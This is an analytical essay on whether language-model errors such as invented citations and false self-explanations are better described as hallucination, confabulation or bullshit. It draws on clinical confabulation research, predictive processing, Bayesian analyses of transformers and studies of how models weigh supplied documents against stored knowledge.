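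None of these outputs is clearly a lie, because a false sentence alone doesn't show that the model represented the truth and aimed to hide it. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model may "lie" in pursuit of a reward, but they treat this as a separate mechanism. If a model can produce bullshit, the term fits all four cases equally well. It would also fit the models' correct answers, because bullshit depends on the speaker's attitude to the truth, not on whether the statement is false.

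The invented citation involves no perception, so it is not a hallucination in the medical sense. If the model had combined two real articles, the result would look like a distorted memory. When no such article exists and every detail is merely plausible, "confabulation" is the closer term. In a letter quoted by AuntMinnie, the psychiatrist Joseph Thornton chose that word for references that do not exist.

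The fork looks more like a hallucination, but a person could report a fork that isn't there for two different reasons. They might see one, or they might have Anton's syndrome, in which people who have gone blind deny that they are blind and may describe a scene they cannot see. Pantsar and Fabry list that syndrome among the disorders that involve confabulation. We can't tell from the description alone which condition the model resembles, because that depends on whether the fork is already present in the network's representation of the image or enters only when the language model writes the sentence.

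In the summary, the model contradicted evidence that was present. The obvious human counterpart is careless reading. De Boer and colleagues mention a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Both people and language models may confidently answer "two", although Noah built the Ark. A strong expectation probably explains that slip. But healthy people often make it, so it should be called a "plain error" and can be explained without a theory of psychosis.

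The false account of how the sum was done is the clearest confabulation of the four. It is fluent and plausible, and it describes the method that schools teach. Like the confabulations people produce when they explain their choices, it is about the speaker's own conduct.

### The dispute over the word

Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue for the term "confabulation" because language models have no sensory experiences to mistake for reality. They think the models' errors are more like those of a confabulating person, who is influenced by existing knowledge, expectations and context to produce incorrect details without recognising them as incorrect. They concede that fewer people know the word. They also compare a language model to a left brain hemisphere that has lost the restraining influence of the right, with a human supervisor providing that restraint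 instead. This anatomical comparison is the weak part of their case, because confabulation is not specific to one side of the brain. It can follow damage to more than 20 different brain areas, according to Dalla Barba and La Corte.

Pantsar and Fabry reject both "hallucination" and "confabulation". They argue that a metaphor should explain something unfamiliar through something better understood, and researchers do not agree on what confabulation is. They add that narrowing the term to memory doesn't help, because a person who confabulates a memory seems to recall an episode from their own past, and a chatbot has no such past. This is a good reason not to treat a model as a patient with amnesia. It is a weaker objection to the wider sense of confabulation, which includes inventing a reason for a choice, because that does not require recalling an episode. A term with several senses can also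 be useful if the writer picks one and keeps to it.

Another objection is that nothing in the model has broken. Undark's *ChatGPT Isn't Hallucinating, It's Bullshitting* (2023) describes "confabulation" as a better term than "hallucination", but notes that in medicine both refer to the result of an apparent malfunction. Marcus, in *Humans versus Machines*, makes a related argument about all comparisons with human error. People say false things because they lie, misremember or fail to think, whereas a language model produces true and false statements by the same process of reconstructing likely words. He adds that the models never check their facts, which is no longer true of systems that search the web or run code, but his main argument still holds. However, healthy people also confabulate, so the word need not imply that something is broken.

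Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, defend confabulation in language models as a by-product of a useful tendency to tell coherent stories. They used a trained classifier to score how story-like replies were, from 0 to 1, in three sets of dialogues. Replies labelled as hallucinated scored higher on average in all three sets, for example 0.620 against 0.518 in FaithDial. But people had written the original replies in FaithDial, so this gap is poor evidence about language models. In the one set where ChatGPT had written all the false replies, those replies averaged 0.655 and the others 0.638, a small difference on which to base the claim that models have a "narrative impulse".

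Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" in a much narrower sense, for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that determines the program's random choices. Asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model may correctly answer "KRAS G12C" on one attempt and wrongly answer "KRAS G12D" on another. The definition excludes systematic failures of reasoning and errors that a model consistently repeats from its training data. It is very useful because it makes confabulation measurable, and Farquhar and colleagues used it to build a detector called semantic entropy. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* also links confabulation to inconsistency but adds a cause, defining it as answering without enough knowledge to support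 the answer.

The narrow definition excludes unsupported answers that are stable. It counts DeepSeek's three different birthdays for Adam Kalai as confabulation, but it would not count a false claim to have carried the one if a model's output always included it. Some patients who confabulate also return to the same false belief day after day. The narrow sense therefore picks out a useful class of model errors, but it differs greatly from the clinical sense.

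The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue for the term "bullshit" in their Scientific American article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*. They contrast ChatGPT with a man who sees a dagger that isn't there. His eyesight is normally connected to the world but has failed here. ChatGPT, they say, only ever tries to produce humanlike text, so its falsehoods are not failed attempts to represent the world. They distinguish "hard" bullshit, which is meant to mislead people about what the speaker is up to, from "soft" bullshit, which requires no such intention, and hold that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind.

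The soft version doesn't fully fit Frankfurt's own text. In the passage that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes, he writes that the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive us about his "enterprise", a requirement the soft version drops. More importantly, indifference to truth can't explain why a model gets Einstein's birthday right and Kalai's wrong, because it would apply to both answers. Models also may not be indifferent to truth. Pantsar and Fabry note that developers fine-tune chatbots partly to make their answers accurate, so the training does respond to truth, if imperfectly.

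Some psychiatrists would drop all these terms. They object that "hallucination" stigmatises people who have hallucinations, and Aarhus University's *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin* reports a proposal to use specific labels such as "non sequitur" or "hasty generalization" instead. These labels suit the summary that contradicts its source, but not the invented citation, where there may be no faulty step of reasoning to name. "Confabulation" still usefully describes that output, but whether it also explains anything depends on what happens in people who confabulate.

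### What confabulating patients do

Most confabulations sound ordinary. Dalla Barba and La Corte describe a 67-year-old woman with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder. When a doctor asked how her illness had begun, she said her throat had been so sore that she couldn't go to school, and her mother had called the doctor. A listener who didn't know her age would have had no reason to doubt her.

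In the studies they review, fewer than 5% of confabulations were bizarre or fantastic stories. In by far the most common kind, the patient reports a habit or repeated event as a single occasion. The false dissertation titles are a close parallel, because the model gives a typical title as the title of one particular dissertation.

Patients who confabulate usually keep much of their general knowledge. They may know who the president is and still be wrong about where they are, what they did yesterday and what they will do tomorrow. Language models typically confabulate about obscure public facts that most patients would not claim to know.

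Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, distinguishes four forms of confabulation that seem to have different causes. Some patients add wrong items when they recall a list in a memory test. Others give false answers in conversation, the form doctors report most often. A few tell fantastic stories. In the form Schnider studies, patients also act on what they say. A retired psychiatrist, hospitalized after an artery in her brain ruptured, believed that she worked there and repeatedly left therapy sessions to see her patients. A young lawyer with an inflamed brain searched desperately for her files because she thought a court was expecting her.

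People who recommend the term "confabulation" for language models often have gap-filling in mind, the idea that patients invent things to cover what they have forgotten. Schnider accepts that gap-filling explains some of the false answers patients give in conversation, but he found no link between it and the confabulations that patients act on. When his group asked patients about people, places and things that do not exist, those who acted on their confabulations were no more likely to answer than other patients with amnesia.

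### Failed checks and missing outcomes

According to the strategic retrieval account, developed by the psychologists Morris Moscovitch and Asaf Gilboa among others, confabulating patients fail to check their memories properly. A question such as "What did you do on Saturday?" brings several memories to mind, many of them from the wrong Saturday. De Boer and colleagues liken the normal check to an editor who makes sure that a memory fits with other memories, with what the person has already said and with the question. If brain damage weakens this check, the patient answers with a wrong but plausible memory.

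Schnider places the failure earlier, in a process he calls reality filtering. His group showed people a long series of pictures and asked them to say when one reappeared. In a second run they used the same pictures and asked only about repeats within that run. Every picture was now familiar, so people had to sense whether they had seen it in this run or only in the first. Healthy people find this easy. Patients who acted on their confabulations wrongly reported many more repeats in the second run than in the first, while other patients with amnesia made about as many errors as before. Patients who recovered on this test also stopped confabulating.

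The process seems too fast for deliberate checking. In healthy people, the brain's electrical response to the critical pictures differs after 200 to 300 milliseconds, but the signals linked to recognition appear at 400 to 600 milliseconds. Schnider concludes that the brain decides whether a memory belongs to the present before the person recognises what the memory is.

Schnider connects this ability with extinction, in which an animal stops responding to a signal once the expected reward no longer follows it. Part of the orbitofrontal cortex, the region above the eyes, has many neurons that fire when an expected reward fails to arrive. Monkeys with damage there have specific trouble with extinction, and Schnider's patients had damage to the same area or to regions connected with it. In one experiment, people with amnesia had to predict which of two faces would have a target on its nose. Those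 who confused reality learned the rule as well as the others, but found it harder to switch to the other face when the target failed to appear. Similarly, the psychiatrist kept looking for the patients she expected, even though she never found them.

Reality filtering is close to predictive processing because an expected outcome that does not occur is a prediction error, although Schnider takes his ideas from research on reward and learning. The damaged tissue in these patients may no longer produce the error signal. A defender of predictive processing might say instead that the patients give the error too little precision, but this explanation is less simple, and the experiments do not measure precision.

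Faulty reality filtering explains only some confabulation. Relatively few patients who give false answers in conversation have this fault. Schnider, Nahum and Ptak (2017), in *What does extinction have to do with confabulation?*, add that it is not associated with other forms of confabulation, or with reality confusion in degenerative dementia. Only a minority of people with the typical damage suffer lasting confusion. Failed checking may account for some of the remaining cases. Gilboa and his co-workers described patients who failed both Schnider's picture task and a task of telling very similar items apart. In healthy people the two tasks produce electrical signals of opposite polarity, so Schnider regards them as testing separate processes, which may both contribute to confabulation in some patients.

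Neither account applies easily to the false dissertation title. The psychiatrist failed to use the evidence around her, including therapy sessions in which she was the patient. A bare question about a dissertation contains nothing that contradicts the model's answer, so there is no missing outcome for the model to detect. Strategic retrieval fits a little better, because the model produces an answer without an adequate check. But the check in a patient compares one memory with others, and a model that has retained nothing about the dissertation has little to compare its answer with.

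### The agent that never entered the maze

In *Understanding, Explanation, and Active Inference*, Parr and Pezzulo (2021) use predictive processing to explain confabulation. They propose that people infer the reasons for their own actions in much the same way as they infer the causes of what they see. Both kinds of inference need data to constrain them. Without that constraint, perception becomes hallucination and self-explanation becomes confabulation. On this account, normal insight into one's own behaviour is a kind of confabulation that evidence keeps in check.

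They illustrated the idea with a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze. The agent starts in the centre. A reward lies in either the left or the right arm, and a cue in the third arm shows which. Once the agent enters the left or right arm, it cannot leave.

The agent's generative model has two levels. The lower one deals with its position, the side of the reward and individual words. The upper one changes more slowly and keeps track of the story: whether the present task is to solve the maze, to listen to a question or to answer it, and which two moves the agent made. Before the agent acts, the model gives each possible plan a probability, which apart from a constant follows this rule:

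log probability of a plan = bias from the upper level − expected distance from preferred outcomes − expected ambiguity of the observations

A visit to the cue scores well because it is informative and helps the agent find the reward. In the normal run, the agent went to the cue, learned that the reward was on the right and went there. When the researchers asked about its first move, it answered that it had not known where the reward was, so it had explored the cue. When they asked about the second, it answered that it had known where the reward was and had gone to collect it. Both answers were true because the upper level had kept a record of the moves.

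In another run, the agent received the question without having been through the maze, which violated its model's assumptions. It was uncertain what it had done. Under its model, it was slightly more likely to have left the centre, since most sensible plans do. The modelled probability that it had ended up in the left or right arm increased over time, since no plan leads out of them.

The agent first answered that it had not known where the reward was and had gone straight to it on the left. This is incoherent even by the agent's own model, in which going straight to the reward implies knowing where it was. The upper level normally keeps the story consistent by passing down its beliefs about the moves, but this time it had no settled beliefs to pass down.

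The simulation then fed the agent's spoken words back to it as observations, just like things it might have seen in the maze. The agent now had apparent evidence that it had not known the location and that it had gone left. On its second attempt, it explained both by saying that it had guessed wrong. This explanation was fully consistent, but none of the events it described had happened.

Parr and Pezzulo compare the missing record to a broken connection in the brain that stops a memory of the maze from reaching the stage where the question is asked. They note that confabulation in patients follows damage to links between frontal, temporal and deeper regions. The simulation doesn't show that this happens in patients. It also resembles the false answers given in conversation more than the conduct of Schnider's psychiatrist, who acted on old memories that were largely real.

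It also supports only the half of the fourth premise about missing input. The researchers made the agent confabulate by removing the events its answers should have described, not by giving its prior too much weight. The agent's inferences from what remained were reasonable.

A more serious limitation is that the agent could not say "I don't know". Parr and Pezzulo left the option out, reasoning that people who have behaved in a certain way generally believe they know why. But the agent was uncertain before it spoke, and the only sentences available to it were definite answers. Parr and Pezzulo suggest adding the option in future, and they speculate that confabulation in patients may be a failure to infer what they do and don't know.

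Of the four false answers, the model's explanation of how it did the sum is closest to this simulation. The model's context contains the numbers and the total, but not necessarily any record of how the network calculated the total. Without that record, the most probable explanation for the model to write is the method taught in school. This similarity does not show whether language models also come to treat their own false statements as evidence, as the agent did.

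### From perceiving to asserting

A theory of perception describes how a system should combine an expectation with an input. To cover confabulation, it must first specify what serves as the input when the question is about the past, a public fact or the speaker's own reasons. The eyes supply evidence automatically, but a speaker asked about a dissertation, for example, has to search memory or documents for evidence and notice if the search finds nothing.

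The theory also needs a rule for when to speak. If the woman listening for the neighbour's dog hears nothing useful, she still has her old estimate of 20 metres. Asked where the dog is, she can say "20 metres", "perhaps 20 metres" or "I have no idea", and she confabulates only if she states the 20 metres as a fact. Her estimate alone does not determine her reply, which also depends on how much a wrong answer would harm her and what she would gain by seeming to know.

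## What could count as senses, prediction error and precision in a language model

The third premise is that models combine a prior with an input as brains do. It needs to be stated more exactly before anyone can test it, because a language model has no ears to supply evidence, unlike the woman listening for the neighbour's dog. If the premise is more than loosely true, a language model should have counterparts to the senses, prediction errors and precision.

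### The loop and the forward pass

*Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (Rao, Sathish and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that Rao and Ballard proposed for the cortex, and *Introduction to Predictive Coding Networks for Machine Learning* (2025) gives a version of it as a short program. The program holds the input fixed and starts every higher level at small random values. Each level then predicts the activity of the level below. The program subtracts the prediction from the actual activity and uses the difference to nudge the higher levels' values towards ones that would have predicted better. It repeats the prediction and adjustment a set number of times or until the values stop changing, which takes longer for an ambiguous input. According to the review *Predictive Coding* (2021), Rao and Ballard's original model had no precision term. Later statistical versions of the theory added one,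 and they multiply each error by its precision.

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. To produce a token, a transformer makes one forward pass, in which it turns each token in the context into a list of numbers and sends the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer begins with attention. For every token, the network computes a query (roughly, what to look for), a key (what the token offers) and a value (the information it can pass on). The better one token's query matches another token's key, the more of the other token's value it receives. A small network then processes each list separately. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's list into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

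| Step | Predictive-coding network | Transformer producing a token |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Fixes the input and gives higher levels arbitrary estimates | Turns every token in the context into a list of numbers |
| Predict | Each level predicts the activity of the level below | The top of the stack predicts the next token |
| Compare | Subtracts each prediction from the actual activity | Makes no comparison, because the next token does not exist yet |
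| Weight | Multiplies each error by its precision | Multiplies each value by an attention weight |
| Revise | Errors from below change the estimates above | Each layer adds to the lists from the layer beneath |
| Repeat | Continues until the estimates settle | Runs once, then again with the chosen token added |

The biggest differences from predictive processing are that a transformer doesn't send a later layer's result back to be checked against an earlier one, and doesn't repeat its computation to correct a guess. The network does run again for each new token, but only to extend the text.

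However, the lack of a loop alone doesn't show that a transformer computes something different from a network that has one. *PotentialEP* (2026) describes a common kind of predictive-coding network in which each layer predicts the next one up. If only the input is fixed, such a network can reduce every error to zero, and it then settles into exactly the state that an ordinary forward pass would compute. The loop changes the result only when something else also constrains the network, such as the correct label during training.

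Still, the models that confabulate are not predictive-coding networks. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) notes that research on predictive coding has included almost no transformers. It trains one with 8.7 million weights on sets of 48 million tokens, each about 1/60,000 the size of the Dolma collection. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) concludes that predictive coding has no practical benefit yet over backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how to adjust a network's weights. One reason is that the loop's steps must run one after another, which is slow on ordinary chips.

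### What the training error measures

In the theory of the brain, as Rao and colleagues explain, prediction errors do two jobs. They quickly update the current estimate of what is out there, and they slowly change the connections between neurons. In a language model, errors normally do only the second job. During pre-training, the program computes an error for each token:

error = −log₂(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

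If a model gives the token that actually comes next a probability of one half, its error is 1 bit, and if it gives that token a probability of 1 in 1,024, its error is 10 bits. Rao and colleagues call training to reduce this error a form of predictive coding, and the term fairly describes how the model learns.

When a language model answers a question, its weights are fixed and there is no actual next token to compare its prediction with. A program could still compute the prediction error on the user's words, because the model assigns probabilities to those too, but the model doesn't normally use the result.

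The training error also measures how well a model fits text, not how well it fits the world. If many web pages claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, a model that expects this claim will have a smaller error on those pages than one that expects the truth. A person's prediction errors, by contrast, can come directly from the world. If a man going downstairs in the dark expects one more step than there is, his foot hits the floor sooner than he expected.

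### Training text as the senses

The comparison may still hold if a language model perceives during training. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) takes this view and uses it to explain hallucination. On this view, internet text is the sensory input, and the model is corrected against it much as a brain corrects its guesses against the senses. But the text comes from countless speakers in different years and settings, whereas a person senses the world from one body, in one place and at one time.

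Kulveit and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a person whose only input is overheard conversation, which switches every few minutes to other speakers in another year. The listener hears that a woman drew her sword and exclaimed that heretics must die. This could come from a history of the Middle Ages, a fantasy story or somebody playing a video game, and the listener must consider all three possibilities to predict the next words. To this listener, invented worlds would seem as real as current affairs. A model trained on text like this has no fixed vantage point from which to tell fiction from fact, so some hallucination is to be expected.

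This explains errors in which a model treats fiction as fact well, such as when it describes a law from a novel as real. It doesn't fit the dissertation example well, because that question was plainly about the real world and all three models gave answers of the right kind. Even a system with a perfectly stable vantage point would lack the title if the title had hardly appeared in its input.

The mapping also leaves a model without senses whenever it answers, because learning has stopped by then. All its answers would therefore be equally uncontrolled, including the correct date of Einstein's birthday. The account may explain why training produces a system prone to mix things up, but it can't distinguish supported answers from unsupported ones.

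Kulveit and colleagues propose two remedies. Developers could present training documents in a more systematic order to keep the surrounding context stable. They could also help the model distinguish its own output from the user's input. Otherwise, its output becomes part of its "sensory" state, which the paper compares to delusion of control, a psychiatric condition in which people experience their own actions as caused by someone else.

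Chat models now come close to the second remedy, since special markers in their context show which turns are the user's and which are the model's. But the markers don't show whether a statement has any support. Chat models invented titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation, so marking who wrote a passage is evidently not enough.

The first remedy could be tested directly by training two models on the same documents, one in random order and the other with related documents grouped together and labelled by source and date. The account predicts that the second model would confuse fiction with fact less often. It gives much less reason to expect fewer errors about obscure dissertations. If both kinds of error fell equally, the likelier explanation would be that order and labels help a model retain facts of any sort.

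### Barenholtz's opposite conclusion

Kulveit and colleagues expect a text predictor to build a model of the world, because language reflects the world. In *LLMs show language does not describe reality* (2026), the cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz draws almost the opposite conclusion. He imagines clay tablets in a lost script and an algorithm that predicts the right side of each tablet from the left. The algorithm would be a great discovery, but nobody would learn from it what the symbols mean. He argues that a language model is in the same position, because it encodes where "red" tends to fall in relation to "blood" and "firetruck" but nothing about the colour. Since the model can still produce coherent language, he concludes that language must contain enough structure to generate its own continuation, and that human speakers may rely on that structure too. *How Do I Know What to Say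 Next?* (2026) points out that he does not claim the brain literally is a language model.

Barenholtz extends the argument to vision in *LLMs show that perception doesn't reveal reality*. If the light reaching the eye carries enough information for the brain to reconstruct the world, he asks, why not use that information to guide behaviour directly? On this view, the brain can use the apparent distance of a door as a cue for moving through it, without an inner model. If he is right, the first premise is false, because there is no model of the world for the senses to correct. Luma's announcement of one of his lectures, *LLMs and the Brain*, lists "confabulatory drift" among the evidence for his view over accounts based on prediction.

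The claim that language models contain no model of the world is the weak point. Barenholtz himself mentions that researchers have read the latitude and longitude of cities from a language model's internal activity, and the state of the board from a network trained only on Othello moves. These results don't prove that the networks use the information, but they make it hard to say that the networks contain only relations between words. The argument about vision also assumes that the input is sufficient, which it often isn't. When the dog stops barking, the woman has to rely on some record of where it was.

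In a comment on the first essay, Phillip Hart adds another objection. He argues that people learn words by connecting them with things, and that a model can learn from patterns in text without that connection only because the people who wrote the text had it.

### The context as the senses

In the other mapping, the context supplies the sensory input and the weights encode the prior. Bhatt uses this mapping, which has the advantage of applying when the model answers.

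"The weights are the prior" is not quite exact, because the weights also determine how the model reads a document. The prior is better defined as the probabilities that the model gives to possible answers when nobody has supplied the document. The posterior is the probabilities it gives with the document in the context. For a question Q, a document D and an answer A, Bayes' theorem then requires:

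P(A | Q, D) ∝ P(A | Q) × P(D | A, Q)

The last term is the likelihood, the probability of seeing this document if A is the correct answer. It accounts for the document's reliability.

Suppose that, before it reads a company's report, a model gives an 80% probability that profits rose and 20% that they fell. The report states that they fell. If reports like this one are right nine times out of ten, the likelihood favours "fell" by nine to one, and the model should raise its probability for "fell" to 69%. If they are right only six times out of ten, it should raise it to just 27%, so "rose" remains more likely.

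Bhatt's uptake measures how far the document moved the answer, but not whether that was the right amount. A move to 69% would be correct for the good report and far too large for the poor one.

The equation on its own is easy to satisfy, because some likelihood will connect any probabilities a model gives with and without the document. To confirm the mapping, researchers would have to vary the document's reliability separately and find that the answer changes by about the predicted amount. They would also have to show that the document changes a strong prior less than a weak one, which experiments can show by using documents that contradict the model's stored knowledge. To support the stronger claim of a shared mechanism, they would need to find where the network represents reliability, change that representation, and see the answer change accordingly.

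*Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* discusses shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Someone who knows that number can decode the message exactly, so expectations about common phrases should obviously be given no weight. Earlier research found that language models solve such ciphers by a mixture of reasoning and memorisation.

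The context also differs from the senses in that it contains not only evidence but also the question, the developer's instructions and the model's own earlier words. A model that ignores a document because it has misread an instruction may look just like one whose prior outweighs the evidence.

### Updating without a loop

A defender of the third premise can reply that a system doesn't need explicit prediction errors if it reaches the right posterior some other way. Through in-context learning, language models can adapt to examples in their context while their weights stay fixed. If this adaptation follows Bayes' theorem, a model combines a prior with an input in the relevant sense.

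Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) tested this in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, using tasks whose exact posterior they could calculate. In one task, each sequence used a new code that paired 20 symbols with 20 others and revealed the pairs one at a time. At the start, any symbol had 20 possible partners, an uncertainty of 4.3 bits. After 18 pairs, each unrevealed symbol had only two, an uncertainty of 1 bit. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such codes and training used 100,000, so the network could not have memorised them. A transformer with 2.7 million weights matched the correct uncertainty to within about a thousandth of a bit. A simpler network with a similar number of weights did far worse.

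The mathematical explanation for this result is that, among all possible predictors, the one with the smallest average training error outputs the exact Bayesian posterior for the next item. Training can therefore use in advance the errors that a brain would use while perceiving, until one forward pass gives the answer that a loop of repeated corrections would have reached.

Models trained on ordinary text do less well. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested how well small open models, such as Llama-3.1-8B, predict coin flips. All of them began with a bias towards heads. Telling them how often the coin landed on heads hardly helped the models without post-training, which still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. Just three sample flips in the context noticeably improved the predictions, but even 100 did not completely remove the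 bias.

This is an odd way to weigh evidence, because a trustworthy statement that a coin lands on heads 20% of the time is far more informative than three flips. The models seem to have responded more to the form of the evidence, a run of examples to continue, than to how informative it was.

Gupta and colleagues then used a coin that changed from 75% heads to 25% halfway through 100 flips. The models' predictions followed Bayes' theorem fairly well once the researchers added a factor, γ, that multiplies the weight of all earlier evidence at each new flip. At γ = 1 nothing is forgotten. The best-fitting γ was 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.47 for its post-trained version. Gupta and colleagues call the discount slight, but at 0.88 the remembered evidence never adds up to more than about eight flips, and at 0.47 it adds up to fewer than two. Forgetting is sensible when the coin changes, but if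 the coin were stable, a model that forgot this fast would never become sure of the coin's bias.

So transformers can combine a prior with evidence correctly, and large language models do so approximately in some settings. This supports the third premise as a description of behaviour. It also creates a difficulty for the fourth, because even a perfect Bayesian predictor of text, which gives every part of its input the right weight, would confabulate. If asked for a dissertation title it had never seen, it would correctly spread its probability over many plausible titles. A program would then pick one, and the reader would see a confident statement.

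### Candidates for precision

Attention weights are the most tempting candidate for precision, partly because of the name. Theorists of predictive processing often explain human attention as an increase in precision, and *Predictive Coding* notes that models with a precision term reproduce standard results from experiments on attention. In a transformer, the weight that a token gives to source j is:

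weight on j = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σᵣ exp(q · kᵣ / √d)

Here q is the token's query, kⱼ is the key of source j, d is the length of these lists, and the sum runs over all available sources.

Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, works out when these weights are exact Bayesian posteriors. The derivation assumes that one source holds the needed information and that the query is a noisy copy of that source's key. If the noise is Gaussian with variance √d, and the sources have suitable prior probabilities, the attention weight on a source equals the probability that it is the right one. Because every source has the same variance, all sources are equally precise in this interpretation, and the weights reflect only relevance. A forged company report may therefore get as much weight as an audited one if both match a question about profits equally well.

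A large attention weight may also have little influence. Chedid points out that moving weight between two sources that carry the same value changes nothing, and that later layers may ignore a change that does occur. Experimental results are mixed. *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025) reports that attention weights closely match exact posteriors in small transformers trained on tasks like the secret code. In the coin experiments, Gupta and colleagues found practically no correlation between how much attention a group of flips received and how good the model's estimate was. Even the close match is with the posterior, the result of weighing the evidence, rather than with the reliability of any one piece.

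The entropy of the next-token distribution measures how widely the model spreads its probability across tokens. It is low when one token dominates and high when many are about equally likely. In Agarwal and colleagues' tasks, it tracked the correct uncertainty almost perfectly. But entropy, too, measures uncertainty after the prior and the input have been combined. In the dog example, the woman's final precision was the same whether she relied mainly on her hearing or on her expectation. Similarly, a model with conclusive evidence that a coin is fair and a model with no evidence about the coin both give heads 50%, so the entropy is 1 bit for each.

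Sampling temperature controls how random the choice of token is. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. In the good company report, if "fell" and "rose" are treated as single tokens, "fell" has a probability of 69% at a temperature of 1, 60% at 2 and 84% at 0.5. The posterior is the prior multiplied by the likelihood, and temperature raises both to the same power, so it can't change the weight of one relative to the other. A developer or user also normally chooses one temperature for the whole answer, regardless of how reliable any particular input is.

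Wong (2026), in *Affinity Is Not Enough*, describes a closer counterpart to precision. Some large models contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Standard routers choose experts by how well they suit the token and don't track how accurate they have been. Wong's router also keeps a running average of each expert's squared errors and multiplies the expert's score by the inverse of that average, which is very nearly the textbook definition of precision. In a small experiment with four experts, the most reliable one ended up with 31 times the precision of the least reliable. When those two swapped noise levels halfway through, Wong's router detected the change within 20 steps, while the standard router never recovered.

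Wong's precision measures how reliable the model's own parts are, not how reliable a document is. It also requires errors to average, so a router can learn that an expert is unreliable only if something reveals the correct output. A model that has just named a dissertation usually gets no such correction. A language model might still have learned to estimate reliability implicitly from how people write about good and bad sources. If so, it should follow a sound document more readily than a dubious one.

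## When a supplied document and stored knowledge disagree

According to the fourth premise, a model produces unsupported content when its input is missing or gets too little weight. The claim about weight is easiest to test with a document that contradicts the model's stored knowledge, because researchers can control what the document contains and measure what the model would have answered without it.

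Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. A model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1, then receives a document that gives the answer as B. If such documents are right 80% of the time, Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds on B by 0.8/0.2, or four, and the probability of B rises to 0.31. The model should still answer A. If such documents are right 99% of the time, the odds on B rise 99-fold, its probability reaches 0.92, and the model should answer B.

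| Probability of B before reading | Document right 60% of the time | Right 80% | Right 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.99 |

The weight a model gives a document should depend on both how certain the model is of its stored knowledge and how reliable the source is. A model that always follows the document will score well on tests where the documents are right and poorly where they are wrong.

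The way a source errs matters too. If there are four options and a mistaken document is equally likely to give any of the three wrong ones, it will give B only a third of the time when B is wrong. A document that is right 80% of the time and gives B as the answer then raises the probability of B from 0.1 to 0.57, provided the model had already ruled out all but B and one other option.

### Two ways to be wrong

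Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, Olympic records, news, dates, names and places, each with a passage containing the answer. They then altered the answer in the passage, slightly or wildly. For example, they multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and changed a name like Bob Green to Rob Greene or Blob Lawnface. Six leading models of the time answered the questions with and without the passage.

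When the models had answered correctly without the passage and the passage was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the false answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. When the models had been wrong and the passage was right, both kept their wrong answer about 4% of the time. The models did sometimes make the error in the fourth premise, keeping a wrong answer despite a correct passage, but they adopted false answers from the passage far more often.

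The models were somewhat less likely to adopt the passage's answer when they were more certain of their own. Each ten-point rise in the probability of a model's own answer lowered its chance of adopting the passage's answer by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. By the arithmetic in the table, as that probability rises from 0.6 to 0.9, each ten-point rise should lower the chance by about 14 points if the passage is right 80% of the time, and by about two if it is right 99% of the time. The models therefore behaved roughly like readers who trust the passage a great deal. But the standard prompt also told them to use the passage, and GPT-4 adopted its answer less often under a looser prompt that invited reasonable judgement, so some of this apparent trust came from following the instruction.

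The models were less likely to adopt a value from a passage when it was implausible. The correct maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation was 30 milligrams, but GPT-4o answered 20 without the passage. It answered 30 with the original passage and 45 when the passage was altered to 45, but went back to 20 when the passage was altered to 300. This is sensible, and it doesn't require judging the source, because a prior that makes 300 very unlikely is enough to reject it.

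Plausibility also helps explain why older results differ. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier studies. In the first, from 2021, models kept their remembered answer 47% of the time after researchers swapped a name in the passage. In the later one, models followed fluent false passages 96% of the time. The paper attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence. It also cites an experiment in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions meant to be answered from stored knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when a plausible passage contradicted that knowledge. *Task Matters* (2025) found that less plausible passages made models rely more on stored knowledge. This helped when the task called for that knowledge, but the same passage can be useful in one task and harmful in another.

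Repeating a false document is a different problem from confabulation, because the model has a source for its answer. In May 2024, Google's search engine advised users to add glue to pizza sauce and to eat one rock a day. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, point out that both answers were faithful to retrieved pages, a joke on a forum and a satirical article. A defender of the brain comparison could say that the model gave its input too much weight, as in the canonical account of psychosis. That may be so, but the fourth premise predicts too little weight, and an account that accepts either needs to specify in advance which one a given model will show.

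### Does the weight follow the source's reliability?

ClashEval varied the content of the passages without telling the models how reliable the passages were. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) varied reliability directly. They added hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)" to four-option questions, and sampled each model's answers up to 500 times to estimate how far the hint moved the odds. In one experiment, the prompt stated the source's accuracy, using nine levels from 0% to 100%.

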